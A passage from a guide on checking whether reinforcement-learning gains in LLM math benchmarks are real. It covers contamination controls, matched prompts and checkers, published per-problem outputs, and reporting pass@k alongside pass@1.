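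3. **Test on problems newer than the model.** The two AIME exams held each year have only 30 problems between them, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error at 30% accuracy is 8.4 points. A 5-point gain could easily vanish or double by chance. Several recent contests together give a more useful result. Changing the numbers in old problems is a weaker control, since the model may have trained on such variations.
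4. **Use the same prompt and checker before and after training.** Try several reasonable prompts on the untrained model, including one with worked examples, and report its best score as well. Choose the prompts on separate problems, so that the choice does not favour either model. Then rescore the stored responses with a second checker, which needs no new training. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which answer extraction alone shifted MATH scores by up to 10 points.
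5. **Publish the outputs for each problem.** Chandak and colleagues ask for these and for the trained weights. Readers can then run a paired test, look for problems that the model probably memorized, and find out whether a different checker changes the result.

A gain that remains after all five controls is good evidence that the training made the model answer more problems correctly. But the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on answer rewards. The trained models were more likely to succeed with few attempts, but over many attempts they solved a narrower range of problems than the base models did.

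A paper that claims training gave a model new ability should report pass@k at large k as well as pass@1. If the model from before training catches up when both have hundreds of attempts, the training mainly improved reliability. A lucky guess is also more likely with that many attempts, so someone should read a sample of the solutions marked correct from both models before deciding which problems each can solve.
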